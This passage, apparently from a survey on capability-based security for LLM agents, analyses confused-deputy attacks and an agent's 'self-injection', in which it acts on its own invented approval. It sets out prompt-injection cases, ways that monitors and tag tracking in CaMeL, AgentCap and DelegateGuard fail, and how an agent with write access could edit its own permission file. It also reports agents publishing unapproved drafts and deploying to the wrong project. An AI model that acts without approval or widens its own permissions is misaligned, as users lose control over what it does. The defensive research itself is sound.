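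The formula is only as accurate as A, which must include effects the agent can cause through other programs. If the agent can message a service that publishes whatever it receives, publishing belongs in A even though the agent has no publishing tool. If an operator later gives that service access to a second website, the agent's authority grows, and G has to include the change. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions that separate current from eventual bounds, and topological from behavioral ones. The cautious choice for A is an eventual, topological bound, which will often be too high but includes every effect that some chain of references makes possible.

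Agents also create resources, such as new files in a project folder. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly count newly created resources as a source of authority, along with what a program starts with and what it receives from others. The formula needs no change if the right to create files in a folder counts as authority over any file the agent might create there.

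Maffeis and colleagues studied web pages that run code from several suppliers and proved a limit much like the one above, which they called "no authority amplification". Any programming language that follows their version of the object-capability model satisfies this limit. They also found a subset of JavaScript that satisfies it without following the model, so a harness could in principle do the same.

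*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this result for agents that delegate work to other agents. In the system it describes, every action that moves data has a chain of active capabilities leading back to a user's grant, and no capability in the chain is broader than its parent. The proof is also by induction over the steps. It depends on a trusted component outside the model to create the first capability in each chain.

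How much this helps against self-injection depends on the size of A. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses a privilege outside C₀, the set of privileges that the user's request carried. If the agent's starting authority A(0) lies within C₀ and nobody grants it more, its own text can't make it a confused deputy, because it has no privilege outside C₀ to use. But most agents start with far more authority than their first task requires.

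### Ambient authority inside the agent

A compiler can hold a reference and use it directly, but a language model only produces text. The harness holds the references and has to work out from the model's text which one to use.

The agent toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic audited look up tools by name. LangChain's companion LangGraph, for example, uses `tools_by_name.get(call["name"])` to find the tool the model named, then runs it with the model's arguments. LlamaIndex does much the same. If the name isn't in its table, LlamaIndex returns a message to the model that the tool was not found, and doesn't treat the attempt as a security event.

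Looking up a name is not a mistake in itself. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a reference from an index, which is data that a program uses to pick one of the references it already holds. A file descriptor is an index into the program's own table of open files, so the program can't reach another program's files by guessing other numbers. A tool name can work the same way if the table of tools contains only what the current task needs.

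A harness restores ambient authority when it keeps all of an agent's references in one table and looks them up by the names the agent writes, even if every reference is unforgeable. Suppose a user has one agent that publishes a weekly newsletter and also proofreads articles. While proofreading, the agent writes "publish", the harness finds a publishing reference under that name, and the call goes through, although the user granted that reference for the newsletter. Authority inside this agent applies automatically to whatever the text names, as it does for a program running under a Unix account.

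The formula still holds here, because publishing was in A from the start, but it doesn't help. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread started by Miller (2026), Jonathan Shapiro describes the underlying problem as a deputy that cannot connect the permission it means to use with the resource it is using. A shared table has the same effect, because the name "publish" doesn't indicate which job the call belongs to.

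Gallo proves that checking references more carefully can't fix this. Suppose the same agent makes two publishing calls with the same reference, one for the newsletter and one because of a stray line in its proofreading notes. A check that considers only the reference must treat both calls the same way, so it will either allow the bad call or refuse the good one. A system must therefore let its checks depend on which request led to the call, stop agents from holding authority from elsewhere while they handle a request, or accept that confused deputies will occur.

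Gallo makes the checks depend on the request and rejects separation as impractical because services need their own authority. Separation seems more realistic for agents, because a harness that can start a subagent with its own context can also give it its own table, containing only a reference to the article.

Dividing the work raises the problem of what happens when the parts come together. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) extends Gallo's model to work that splits into branches and joins again, and gives a conservative rule for the join:

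C(e) ⊆ ⋂ C(p), for all p in Pred(e)

Here e is the step where the branches meet, Pred(e) is the set of steps leading directly into it, and C is the authority each step carries. The joined step keeps only the authority that every branch had. If a main agent combines a proofreader's report with material from the newsletter job, that step can't publish, because the proofreader couldn't. This is safe but inconvenient, since the user may well want the newsletter to go out with the proofreader's corrections, and someone would then have to make a new grant.

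A harness might instead ask the model to state its purpose. *AgentCap* looks up the requested capability in a catalog and checks the stated purpose against a list of purposes allowed for that capability. The paper does not treat the statement as evidence of good behavior, since it comes from the model. An agent that has mistaken its own "publish" for the user's would presumably state that it intends to publish, and an ordinary publishing capability would allow that purpose, so the request would pass this check.

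### Tools that contain many authorities

A harness may also give its agent one reference that permits thousands of effects. The usual example is a shell, which lets the agent do everything the user's account can do, even if it is the only tool on the agent's list.

Removing an agent's publishing tool does not necessarily prevent it from publishing. The agent that put Dwyer's unfinished article online used a "deploy skill", a set of instructions for publishing. But Dwyer had also given his agents access to the file that lists his servers and how to log in to them, and they could work out the right options for `rsync`, a program that copies files to another machine. With a shell and this access, an agent could still have published the article without the skill. The formula holds here too, but A(0) is too large for anyone to list its contents.

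Passwords and access tokens cause a different problem because they are text that gives access. The object-capability model separates data from access, but a web service that accepts a token from anyone who presents it does not. If an agent finds such a token in a configuration file, it gains authority that no principal granted, and it can copy the token into its notes for a later session. To avoid this, the harness has to store tokens where the agent can't read them and add a token to a call only after the model has produced the call.

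Small errors in the software that enforces the rules can have the same result. Maffeis and colleagues examined ADsafe, Yahoo's system for confining the code in web advertisements. One of its library functions returned the page's global object if called with no arguments, which gave the advertisement access to the whole page. Another function was meant to block the creation of "script" elements, but it read the requested name twice, once to check it and once to use it. The researchers passed it an object that produced "div" on the first reading and "script" on the second. ADsafe's developer fixed these faults promptly.

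An agent's harness can make the same mistake. It might check that a file path lies inside the project folder, but the path could be a link to a file elsewhere. *Beyond Proof of Possession* therefore requires the check to cover the operation and the resource that the call reaches after the system follows any links, aliases or redirects.

### Grants that the agent can write

The argument assumes that grants happen outside the model. Many harnesses keep permissions in a settings file, such as a list of commands the agent may run without asking the user. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the file, it can add "publish" to the list, and its authority grows when the harness next loads the file. G(t) can still include this change, but G(t) then depends on what the agent writes, so the formula no longer limits the agent's authority.

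Settings that instruct an agent differ from settings that grant it permissions, though both may be in neighboring files. On Young's page, a false user message requested a change to CLAUDE.md. That change would have influenced what later sessions tried to do, without giving them access to anything new. A similar edit to a permissions file would have increased their authority.

To keep G outside the model, Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage, including when an operator writes the policy in advance. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because whatever corrupted the model's tool call could also have corrupted the rule for judging it. Taken literally, this would prevent an operator from adopting rules that a model drafted, even after careful review, which seems too strict. But it does rule out the common shortcut of letting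 the agent infer permissions from the user's request.

Stored text can also get around the limit if a later job acts on it. *Beyond Proof of Possession* describes a request that changes a file, a queue or a program's memory and then ends. Later, a timer starts a new job, which receives its own authority and reads what the request left behind. For example, a proofreading agent with no publishing access might write "ready to publish" in a shared task list, and a nightly job with publishing access might act on it. The agent's text would then determine how the nightly job used its authority, even though no authority was granted in response to the text.

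With careful accounting, the proofreading agent's A included publishing through the nightly job all along, but whoever set up the agent may not have known that the job reads the task list. *Beyond Proof of Possession* proves that confused deputies are impossible, assuming that every effect passes a check and that the system attributes every effect to the request that caused it. The paper acknowledges that its construction can't guarantee this attribution when influence travels through stored text. This is a large gap for agents, because much of their work involves writing text and reading it later.

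### What Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved

Suppose that a harness satisfies all the premises. In 2016 Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities still can't prevent every confused deputy attack.

The definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks uses a small programming language. A program in this language is a series of commands that run in order, each at some level of authority. Every memory location has an owner, and a command may write to a location only if its level is at least as high as the owner's. One place in the series is left open for an attacker's commands, and the attacker would like to change a particular set of locations.

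The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever commands the attacker runs, at least one of these holds for every location r in that set:

1. No adversary control: r would have ended with the same value if the attacker had run any other commands.
2. Direct adversary write: the attacker could have put that final value in r without the deputy's help.

A confused deputy attack on a location r requires that the attacker can affect r but could not have written the value there alone. An attacker who could have written it alone would not need a deputy.

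Their version of Hardy's compiler looks like this:

⊥{•} ∘ ⊤{(!R_rO) := compile(!R_rS)}

The part before the circle runs first, at the lowest level of authority, ⊥, and the dot marks where the attacker's commands go. The compiler then runs at the highest level, ⊤. It reads a source program from r_S, reads the output location from r_O, and writes the compiled program to that location.

Under access-control rules, the attacker can put a write reference to a protected location r into r_O, and the compiler overwrites r. Both conditions fail, because the attacker can control the value left in r by changing the source program, and couldn't have written that value directly. Under capability rules, the attacker can't produce a write reference to r. The attacker could already write to any location they can pass to the compiler, so the condition on direct writes is satisfied.

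Capabilities do not stop this shorter program:

⊥{•} ∘ ⊤{W_r := !R_r′}

The deputy copies the contents of r′ into r. The attacker may write to r′ but not to r. If the attacker puts 42 in r′, r ends up with 42. This is a confused deputy attack because the attacker controls a value it could not have written directly. The capability rules don't prevent it, because the deputy's code contained the write reference to r from the beginning and the attacker supplied only a number. Rajani and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them to the database.

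In another of their examples, the attacker doesn't even supply the number:

⊥{•} ∘ ⊤{if !R_rA then W_rH := 41 else W_rH := 42}

Here the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location r_H, and both numbers are in its own code. The attacker controls only r_A, which contains "true" or "false", but can use it to choose which number the deputy writes.

In the compiler example, the attacker explicitly designates the target by supplying a reference. In the other two examples, the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences how it is used, which the paper calls implicit designation. Capabilities prevent attacks that use explicit designation. They prevent all attacks only if neither the privileged code nor the starting memory contains a write reference to any protected location that interests the attacker. This is easy to prove because nobody can then write to those locations.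 The paper acknowledges that such restrictions make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". Hardy's compiler, for instance, could not have kept its statistics under them.

The definition also needs an exception for intended influence. In the paper's full compiler example, the compiler computes the customer's bill from the source program. A customer can change the bill by submitting a longer program, and should be able to. The programmer can therefore mark the billing code as endorsed, meaning it deliberately acts on someone else's data, and the definition then excludes it. The proof does not check whether the code deserves this endorsement, which is a matter of judgement.

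The theorem arguably stretches the term "confused deputy". In the thread that Miller started, Alan Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its own permissions on a resource that another party chose. By that definition, the program that copies 42 is not a confused deputy, because its own code chose the location. Supporters of capabilities could accept everything in the paper and still call SQL injection a different kind of bug. That usage is reasonable, but it doesn't make capabilities any more effective against the attack. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit for agents, concerning data that leaks through a destination the agent is allowed to use.

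### Integrity and provenance

Rajani and colleagues based their definition on information-flow integrity, a stricter requirement from earlier research. A program has integrity if neither the attacker's commands nor the untrusted part of the starting memory can affect the protected part of memory at the end. They prove that every program with integrity is free from confused deputy attacks, but that some programs without integrity are free from them too. Their counterexample is a program that has no place for the attacker's commands and copies the value of a location the attacker could write to into a protected one. The final protected value depends on an untrusted starting value, so the program lacks integrity. But no attacker acts during the run, so there is no attack.

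Self-injection can look much like that counterexample, because an agent's saved notes are part of its starting memory and no attacker needs to be present when it reads them. The right requirement is therefore probably integrity, with the agent's own text treated as untrusted when the system checks whether somebody gave permission.

To enforce their definition without the severe restrictions, the researchers turned to provenance. Their system labels each value with the least trusted source that went into it, and checks the labels before each write. For a write of value v to location r, the full check is

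ℓ_r ⊓ ℓ_v ⊓ pc ≥ O(r)

Here ℓ_r is the label on the reference, ℓ_v is the label on the value, and O(r) is the level of the location's owner. pc is the label on the conditions that led the program to this command, and ⊓ combines labels into one no more trusted than any of them. If an untrusted value decides an "if", every command inside that "if" has an untrusted pc. A version with less overhead, called explicit-only, leaves out pc, so it tracks where values are copied but not how they affect which commands run.

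| Program | Is there an attack? | Capabilities | Explicit-only provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caller chooses the compiler's output location | Yes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The deputy copies the attacker's number | Yes | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| The attacker's "true" or "false" selects 41 or 42 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Less trusted data selects 41 or 42, with no attacker | No | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

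Full provenance prevents every attack in the language, except in code that the programmer has endorsed. But it slows execution and rejects some harmless programs, such as the one in the last row.

*AgentCap* applies something like the explicit-only version to agents. The policy's author marks some arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, the system refuses the payment. If it also appears in the user's instructions, the payment can go through. This protects the argument's value, but untrusted text can still influence whether the agent makes the call.

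The full version would be hard to apply to a language model. Any part of a model's output may depend on anything in its context, so one untrusted line would make pc untrusted for every later call. A strict check would block nearly all of the agent's work on protected resources, unless someone endorsed each action or the harness kept untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### One draft under four arrangements

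In a simplified version of Dwyer's case, a user asks an agent to proofread a draft and report the errors. The agent finds five, then writes "the errors are intentional, publish" and mistakes this for the user's reply. It writes the same line and makes the same mistake in each arrangement below.

In the first arrangement, the agent has a credential for the whole session that lets it publish anything to any of the user's websites. The user asked it only to read the draft, preview it and report back. The agent calls the publishing tool, the server accepts the credential, and the draft goes online with its errors. The line added nothing to the agent's authority, because A(0) already included publishing. The agent is a confused deputy, and it could also have published other content or published to the wrong site. Dwyer mentions that one of his agents had earlier deployed to the wrong project.

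Suppose the agent has no publishing tool. It holds a reference for reading the draft, another for running the preview, and a channel for reporting to the user. When it tries to publish, the harness finds no such tool and the call fails. By the induction above, any later attempt will also fail unless somebody grants access. The protection disappears if the agent also has a shell that can log in to the web server. The agent can still do some harm through its report. If it leaves out the five errors because it wrongly believes the user said they were intentional, the user may publish the draft believing it is clean.

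The third arrangement fails even though its capabilities are sound. The user wants the agent to correct the draft, show the result, and publish it once the user is satisfied. To save a step later, the harness gives the agent a publishing capability at the start. It is an object capability in the strict sense, and it permits only publishing this article on this website, once. The agent finds the five errors, writes "the errors are intentional, publish", and publishes the uncorrected draft.

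No check on the capability would have caught this, because the reference was genuine, unused, and for the right article and website. A principal had granted it, so A properly included publishing. Explicit-only provenance would not have helped either, because the article and the website both came from the user's request. The situation matches the program that chooses between 41 and 42, because the deputy already had the reference and a line of untrusted text determined whether the deputy used it.

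If the privilege is "publish the article", it was inside C₀, so by Gallo's definition the agent was not a confused deputy. But the user had agreed to publication on a condition, and that condition existed only as text in the conversation. Narrowing the capability in the usual ways, with an earlier expiry date or fewer uses, would not have added the condition.

The fourth arrangement puts the condition into the grant by making the grant valid for only one approved version of the text. It identifies that version by its hash, a short value computed from the text that in practice changes if even one character changes.

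1. The agent corrects the draft and submits it for approval.
2. The harness stores a fixed copy, computes its hash, and shows that copy to the user.
3. The user approves it with a control that the model can't operate.
4. The harness creates a capability that publishes only text with that hash, and works only once.
5. When the agent uses the capability, the publishing service computes the hash of the text it is about to put online, and refuses if the two differ.

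If the agent writes "the errors are intentional, publish" before the user approves anything, it has no capability to publish. If it writes that line after the user approves a text, it can publish only that text. In the formula, G(t) now contains "publish version 2" instead of the third arrangement's "publish the article".

The agent still decides whether and when to publish. Under the strict definition from 2016, its text therefore influences the website, which could end up with either the old page or the approved one. By approving the new version, the user endorses that influence and has presumably accepted both outcomes.

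Limiting the capability to one use prevents the agent from publishing version 2 again a month later and overwriting a newer correction. Gallo notes that common remedies for reuse, such as numbers that work only once and tokens tied to a particular context, all make the check depend on which request led to the action. The hash must also cover everything a reader will see. If the article loads a chart from a separate file that the agent can edit, the chart could change after the approval. The hash doesn't help if the user approves the corrected draft without reading it, because any errors the agent missed will still go online with the user's permission.

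## Agent systems built on capabilities, and their test results

A harness has to check the agent's calls outside the model to limit publishing to one approved draft. Researchers have built several systems that do this, mainly to stop attackers. A "publish" that the agent wrote itself can still enter these systems as part of a plan, an argument to a call, or a message to another agent, and the systems differ in how they treat it.

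Most of the test results come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, Slack and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, in which the agent also encounters an attacker's instruction, for example in a file it has to read. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, in which the attacker wants to cause direct harm or steal data. Both report utility (the share of users' tasks the agent completes) and the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted).

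### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pattern with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. The planning model has not seen the channel.
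2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the tags of the messages.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

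If a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the model to send out a file of passwords, the quarantined model might obey, but it can only return a strange address. The program still has the same three steps, and the policy can refuse an address that came from an untrusted source.

CaMeL's "capabilities" are the tags. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a screen, describes them as "metadata tags". Only the interpreter has access to the tools, and it calls the ones named in the program if the policies allow it.

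CaMeL handles the agent's own text differently depending on which model wrote it. If the quarantined model proofreads an article and writes "the errors are intentional, publish", the interpreter stores the sentence as a value. The planning model never reads it, and a plan for proofreading contains no publishing step. If the user had asked the agent to publish the article once it was clean, though, the plan would contain an "if", and the quarantined model's answer could determine whether the article was published. CaMeL can extend a condition's tag to the calls that depend on it, so a strict policy could block publication here, but it would also block publication when the article really was clean.

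CaMeL trusts text from the planning model much more than text from the quarantined model. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that examines the plan before it runs and assigns values one of four levels of trust. Output from the quarantined model ranks lowest, and values written directly into the plan rank highest, above values from the user's own request. This ranking makes sense as a defense against attackers, because the planning model has not read anything they wrote. But if the planning model invents an account number and writes it into the plan, the check ranks that number above one the user typed. The levels are adjustable, and a planner that reads only a short request has fewer chances to mix up who said what than an agent far into a long session.

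### Where CaMeL's tags fail

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined CaMeL's interpreter and found several ways for a value to lose its tag. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer string, the result counts as trusted. CaMeL also updates a variable's tag only on the branch of an "if" that runs, but a variable that keeps its old value because a branch didn't run may also reveal that a secret condition was true.

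Another gap involves text from the harness. When a plan fails, CaMeL gives the planning model an error message and asks for a new plan. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so each attempt starts with clean tags even though the error may depend on untrusted or secret data. CaMeL censors the messages to limit the damage, but the paper does not prove that this is enough.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that closes these gaps, and proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Each conversation in LLMbda has a single label, which rises when untrusted text enters the conversation, and the model's reply inherits that label. If an agent reads a web page and then writes "the user has agreed", that sentence is as untrusted as the page. This seems the right rule for text an outsider may have influenced. It does little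 about an approval the model invents without outside influence, because unlabelled text counts as trusted, and so does the model's reply to it.

The test agent, Randori, first practises its plan in a simulated world, where it can make mistakes and retry without reading untrusted data. It then runs the finished plan for real. The planning model may write "endorse" into the plan, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Some tasks need this, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. But the agent's own text can then raise the trust level of data, and the language does not stop the planner from endorsing too freely.

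On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks occurred when the task was to pay a bill from a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan had endorsed them. Without endorsement, Randori blocked these attacks but completed fewer tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the same suite. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the policies reduced completed runs from 34 to 18. The uncertainty on each completion rate is above 20 percentage points because the suite has only 16 distinct tasks, but the drop was similar for both models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

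In one failure with the policies off, the plan undid the separation between the two models. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read instructions from the file and called the matching tool for each, so the file's author could choose what the agent did.

CaMeL's separation can also fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The main agent never obeyed the instruction, but it put the summary into a sentence for the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, and its planning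 model added the email to its plan.

This is the earlier reporting-database problem with a hostile sentence inside the instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner reads only the instructions. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol. The instruction channel still carries whatever the main agent's planner writes, so the protocol would not have stopped the unrequested database restart.

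Systems of this kind can also take tools away once the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies when this works for agents that fix a plan in advance. An agent passes Dongol's standard if an injection lets the attacker learn only what they could also learn from a comparison agent that runs the same plan but never obeys outsiders. Dongol proved that an agent passes if the harness revokes every tool an injection could call no later than the first untrusted read and never restores them. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single call. Revoking the sending tool just after the agent reads an email is too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory. Because both agents run the same plan, the standard can't detect the planner's own mistakes.

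### AgentCap issues a token for each call

Many agents have no fixed plan and choose each call after reading the last result. *AgentCap* keeps this loop. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it, and a gateway in front of the tools checks the token before the call runs. The token is a tuple:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

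The table explains the fields, with examples from the system's banking policy.

| Field | Meaning | For a payment |
|---|---|---|
| u, s | The agent and the session | This agent, in this session only |
| a, r | The action and the resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| i | The purpose the model declared | "pay_bill" or "send_payment" |
| q, e, b | Time of issue, expiry, and number of calls | Valid for 30 seconds and one call |
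| θ | The agent's trust score at issue | At least 0.8 |
| P | Other capabilities the agent must already hold | Reading the balance |
| G | Groups that limit which capabilities the agent may hold together | "financial_write" |
| j, ρ | The token's identifier and a link to the audit record | |

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The system has not confined the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
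2. The policy's catalog contains the capability.
3. Sensitive arguments have an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for every prerequisite in the same session.
7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with those it already has.

The engine checks the recipient's source before it issues the token, but the token does not name the recipient or the amount. The protection therefore appears to depend on the harness sending the same arguments to the tool afterwards.

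The check on sources rejects a recipient found only in untrusted text, but it is harder to apply to an account number that the model made up, because that number has no source. *AgentCap* says in one place that the system rejects values with purely untrusted support, and in another that it may reject values without trusted support. An invented number would fail under the second, stricter version, but the first doesn't clearly cover it. The paper leaves memory, summaries and transfers between sessions to future work, so it doesn't settle how to treat a recipient that remains only in the agent's own summary.

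The declared purpose is another piece of text that the agent writes. In the AgentDojo tests, the harness added the list of permitted purposes to the tool description, so the model was choosing from answers the policy would accept. The signed token proves that the engine approved a request under the label "pay_bill" and stops the agent from reusing that token under an unrelated label, but it can't prove why the model made the request.

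Retrying can lower the agent's trust score t, however. Each refusal reduces t to 0.7t, while each normal outcome raises it only to t + 0.01(1 − t). From the default start of 0.8, three refusals lower the score to 0.274, and the system revokes all of the agent's tokens and confines it. Even one refusal lowers it to 0.56, below the 0.8 needed for a payment. By these formulas, the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could pay again. An agent that keeps acting on an invented approval would soon lose trust, but so might one that makes an honest mistake early in a long session.

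An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. If the parent's token has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

so the child can do the same thing at most as often and for at most as long. The gateway checks every link back to the token that the policy engine signed. A supervising agent can write "the user wants you to pay this", but the worker still can't pay without a delegated token.

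The tests compared two models with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with | Utility under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

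On tasks without attacks, utility on AgentDojo fell by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. Each condition was run only once over all the tasks, so the small rise in GPT-4o's utility on AgentDojo may be noise. The falls in attack success seem too large to be noise.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were designed only to produce a false written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot detect. Others used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or came through an unlabelled field. These are gaps in the human-written policy. For AgentDojo, the author wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the list of user tasks, and froze them before the test. Few companies will have such a complete list of what their users will ask.

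### DelegateGuard and permission to move data

Tran-Truong and colleagues built DelegateGuard for agents that divide work among themselves. A trusted component outside the model turns the user's authorization into a root grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the grant's purpose. L is the set of labels on the data the agent may move, O the operations it may perform, and S the destinations it may use. The depth d limits how many times agents can pass the grant on, and r records whether somebody has revoked it. Each grant has an unforgeable identifier in the monitor's table, so a grant is closer to an object capability than CaMeL's tags are.

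Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant covers data labelled as confidential contract text, the operations of transforming and transmitting it, and one destination, the reply to the user. The contract contains a hidden line telling the agent to send its clauses to an outside web address. When the worker tries, the monitor applies a test with six parts, and the call must pass all of them:

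- The agent making the call holds the grant.
- The stated purpose falls within p.
- The operation is in O.
- Every label on the data is in L.
- The destination is in S.
- Neither this grant nor any grant above it in the chain has been revoked.

The outside address is not in S, so the monitor refuses the action. It also records what prompted the action, such as a tool's output or shared memory, but only for later audits. A worker that had invented the user's consent would get the same refusal as one that had obeyed the contract.

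Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it. This helps with a kind of self-injection that expiry times handle poorly. A user might stop a task while a worker still has "continue with the next step" in its queue. When the worker resumes and tries to send its results, the monitor finds that its grant derives from a cancelled one and blocks the send, even though the destination was permitted a moment earlier.

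Like *AgentCap*, DelegateGuard lets the agent state a purpose. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried to exploit this by having agents claim a purpose with a suitable name. The attack gained no extra access, because the purpose adds no labels or destinations to the grant.

The main benchmark has 45 attacked cases, one for each combination of five office workflows, three places to hide the attack and three kinds of violation. The violations are sending data outside, giving another agent more authority than the delegating agent has, and acting after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate counterparts. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a check that the code follows its specification, since each attack requires something that the grant plainly lacks. Two small models given the same attacks proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the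 monitor blocked every attempt.

A separate test used longer conversations, in which the model received the monitor's refusals and could revise its plan. Combining the five workflows with three agent arrangements and three hiding places again gave 45 attacked cases. Qwen2.5-7B leaked data in 38 of them (84.4%) without protection and in 9 (20%) with DelegateGuard. It completed all 45 tasks that had no attack. In one case, the model tried the same forbidden address again after receiving a refusal.

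It isn't clear how much of this improvement required capabilities. In a similar test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations also reduced leakage to 0.20. DelegateGuard did better on ten extra cases that the list let through. In five, the worker acted after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

All these systems also depend on the person or program that sets up the root grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

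### Why a permitted destination can still leak

All nine leaks in the long conversations came from the code-review workflow, where the agent had to post a comment in a repository whose comments outsiders could read. The grant had to include these comments as a destination, because the agent couldn't do its job otherwise.

Proposition 1 in the DelegateGuard paper states a general limit on any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the message's content and length. If an attacker can see any permitted destination, there is a run in which the agent delivers secret content there and the monitor allows it.

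The proof takes a harmless message m that the monitor permits. Let D be its decision for holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L, destination s and chain of grants c. Now replace m with a message m′ that contains a secret, and keep everything else the same. Since D does not depend on the message,

D(h, p, o, L, s, c, m′) = D(h, p, o, L, s, c, m) = permit

The agent posts m′, and anyone who can see s can read the secret.

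Whether an agent can "keep everything else the same" depends partly on who assigns the labels. DelegateGuard lets the agent declare which labels apply to the data it is moving, so a compromised agent can leave one out. If the harness tracked labels itself, as CaMeL's interpreter does, a secret from another project would arrive with its own label and the monitor could refuse it. The proposition would still hold for secrets whose labels the grant allows at that destination, such as the embargoed vulnerability that the agent had to discuss in the code-review workflow.

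In a smaller test, a monitor that searched every outgoing message for the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages because they contained confidential text that their recipients were supposed to receive.

The same argument applies to false approvals. If an agent may post comments, a monitor that ignores content can't distinguish "the tests pass" from "the maintainer has approved this change". Another agent might read the second comment and merge the code. The monitor can prevent that only by controlling who may merge.

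### Capabilities in the types of agent-written code

Some researchers have the agent write whole programs, which they check before running. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one such system, TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. The agent writes in Scala, a strongly typed programming language whose compiler works out what type of value each expression produces and rejects programs that combine values of incompatible types. In TACIT, a value's type also records which capabilities it can use, and these are object capabilities in the original sense.

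The agent receives secret data in a sealed wrapper called `Classified`. It can apply a function to the contents only if the function uses no capabilities. For example, it can count the words in a secret contract, but the count is also wrapped. If a function writes the contract to an ordinary file, its type shows that it uses a file capability, and the compiler rejects the program.

Types also limit how long access lasts. The agent opens a folder for the length of one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to carry the access out of the block. If the agent later reads "I have access to the data folder" in its own notes, that note does not restore access. The agent must open the folder again in a new block, within whatever limits the harness sets.

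When an agent in TACIT prints a secret value, the user sees the real text and the agent sees "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". Because the agent never sees the secret, its own summaries and notes can't contain it. A separate trusted model writes any summary of secret data, and the summary stays in a wrapper. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL has a weakness here, because a value loses its tags once a model reads it as ordinary text in a conversation.

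This protects secrets but does little to check whether the user has permitted an action. TACIT does not stop text from influencing the agent, as its designers acknowledge. If the agent may write to a project folder, a program that overwrites a file there because of an invented "go ahead" still type-checks. A designer could probably extend TACIT to cover this case. Opening a `Classified` value already requires a permission object that the agent can't create. A publishing function could similarly require an "approved draft" object that only the user's approval button would produce.

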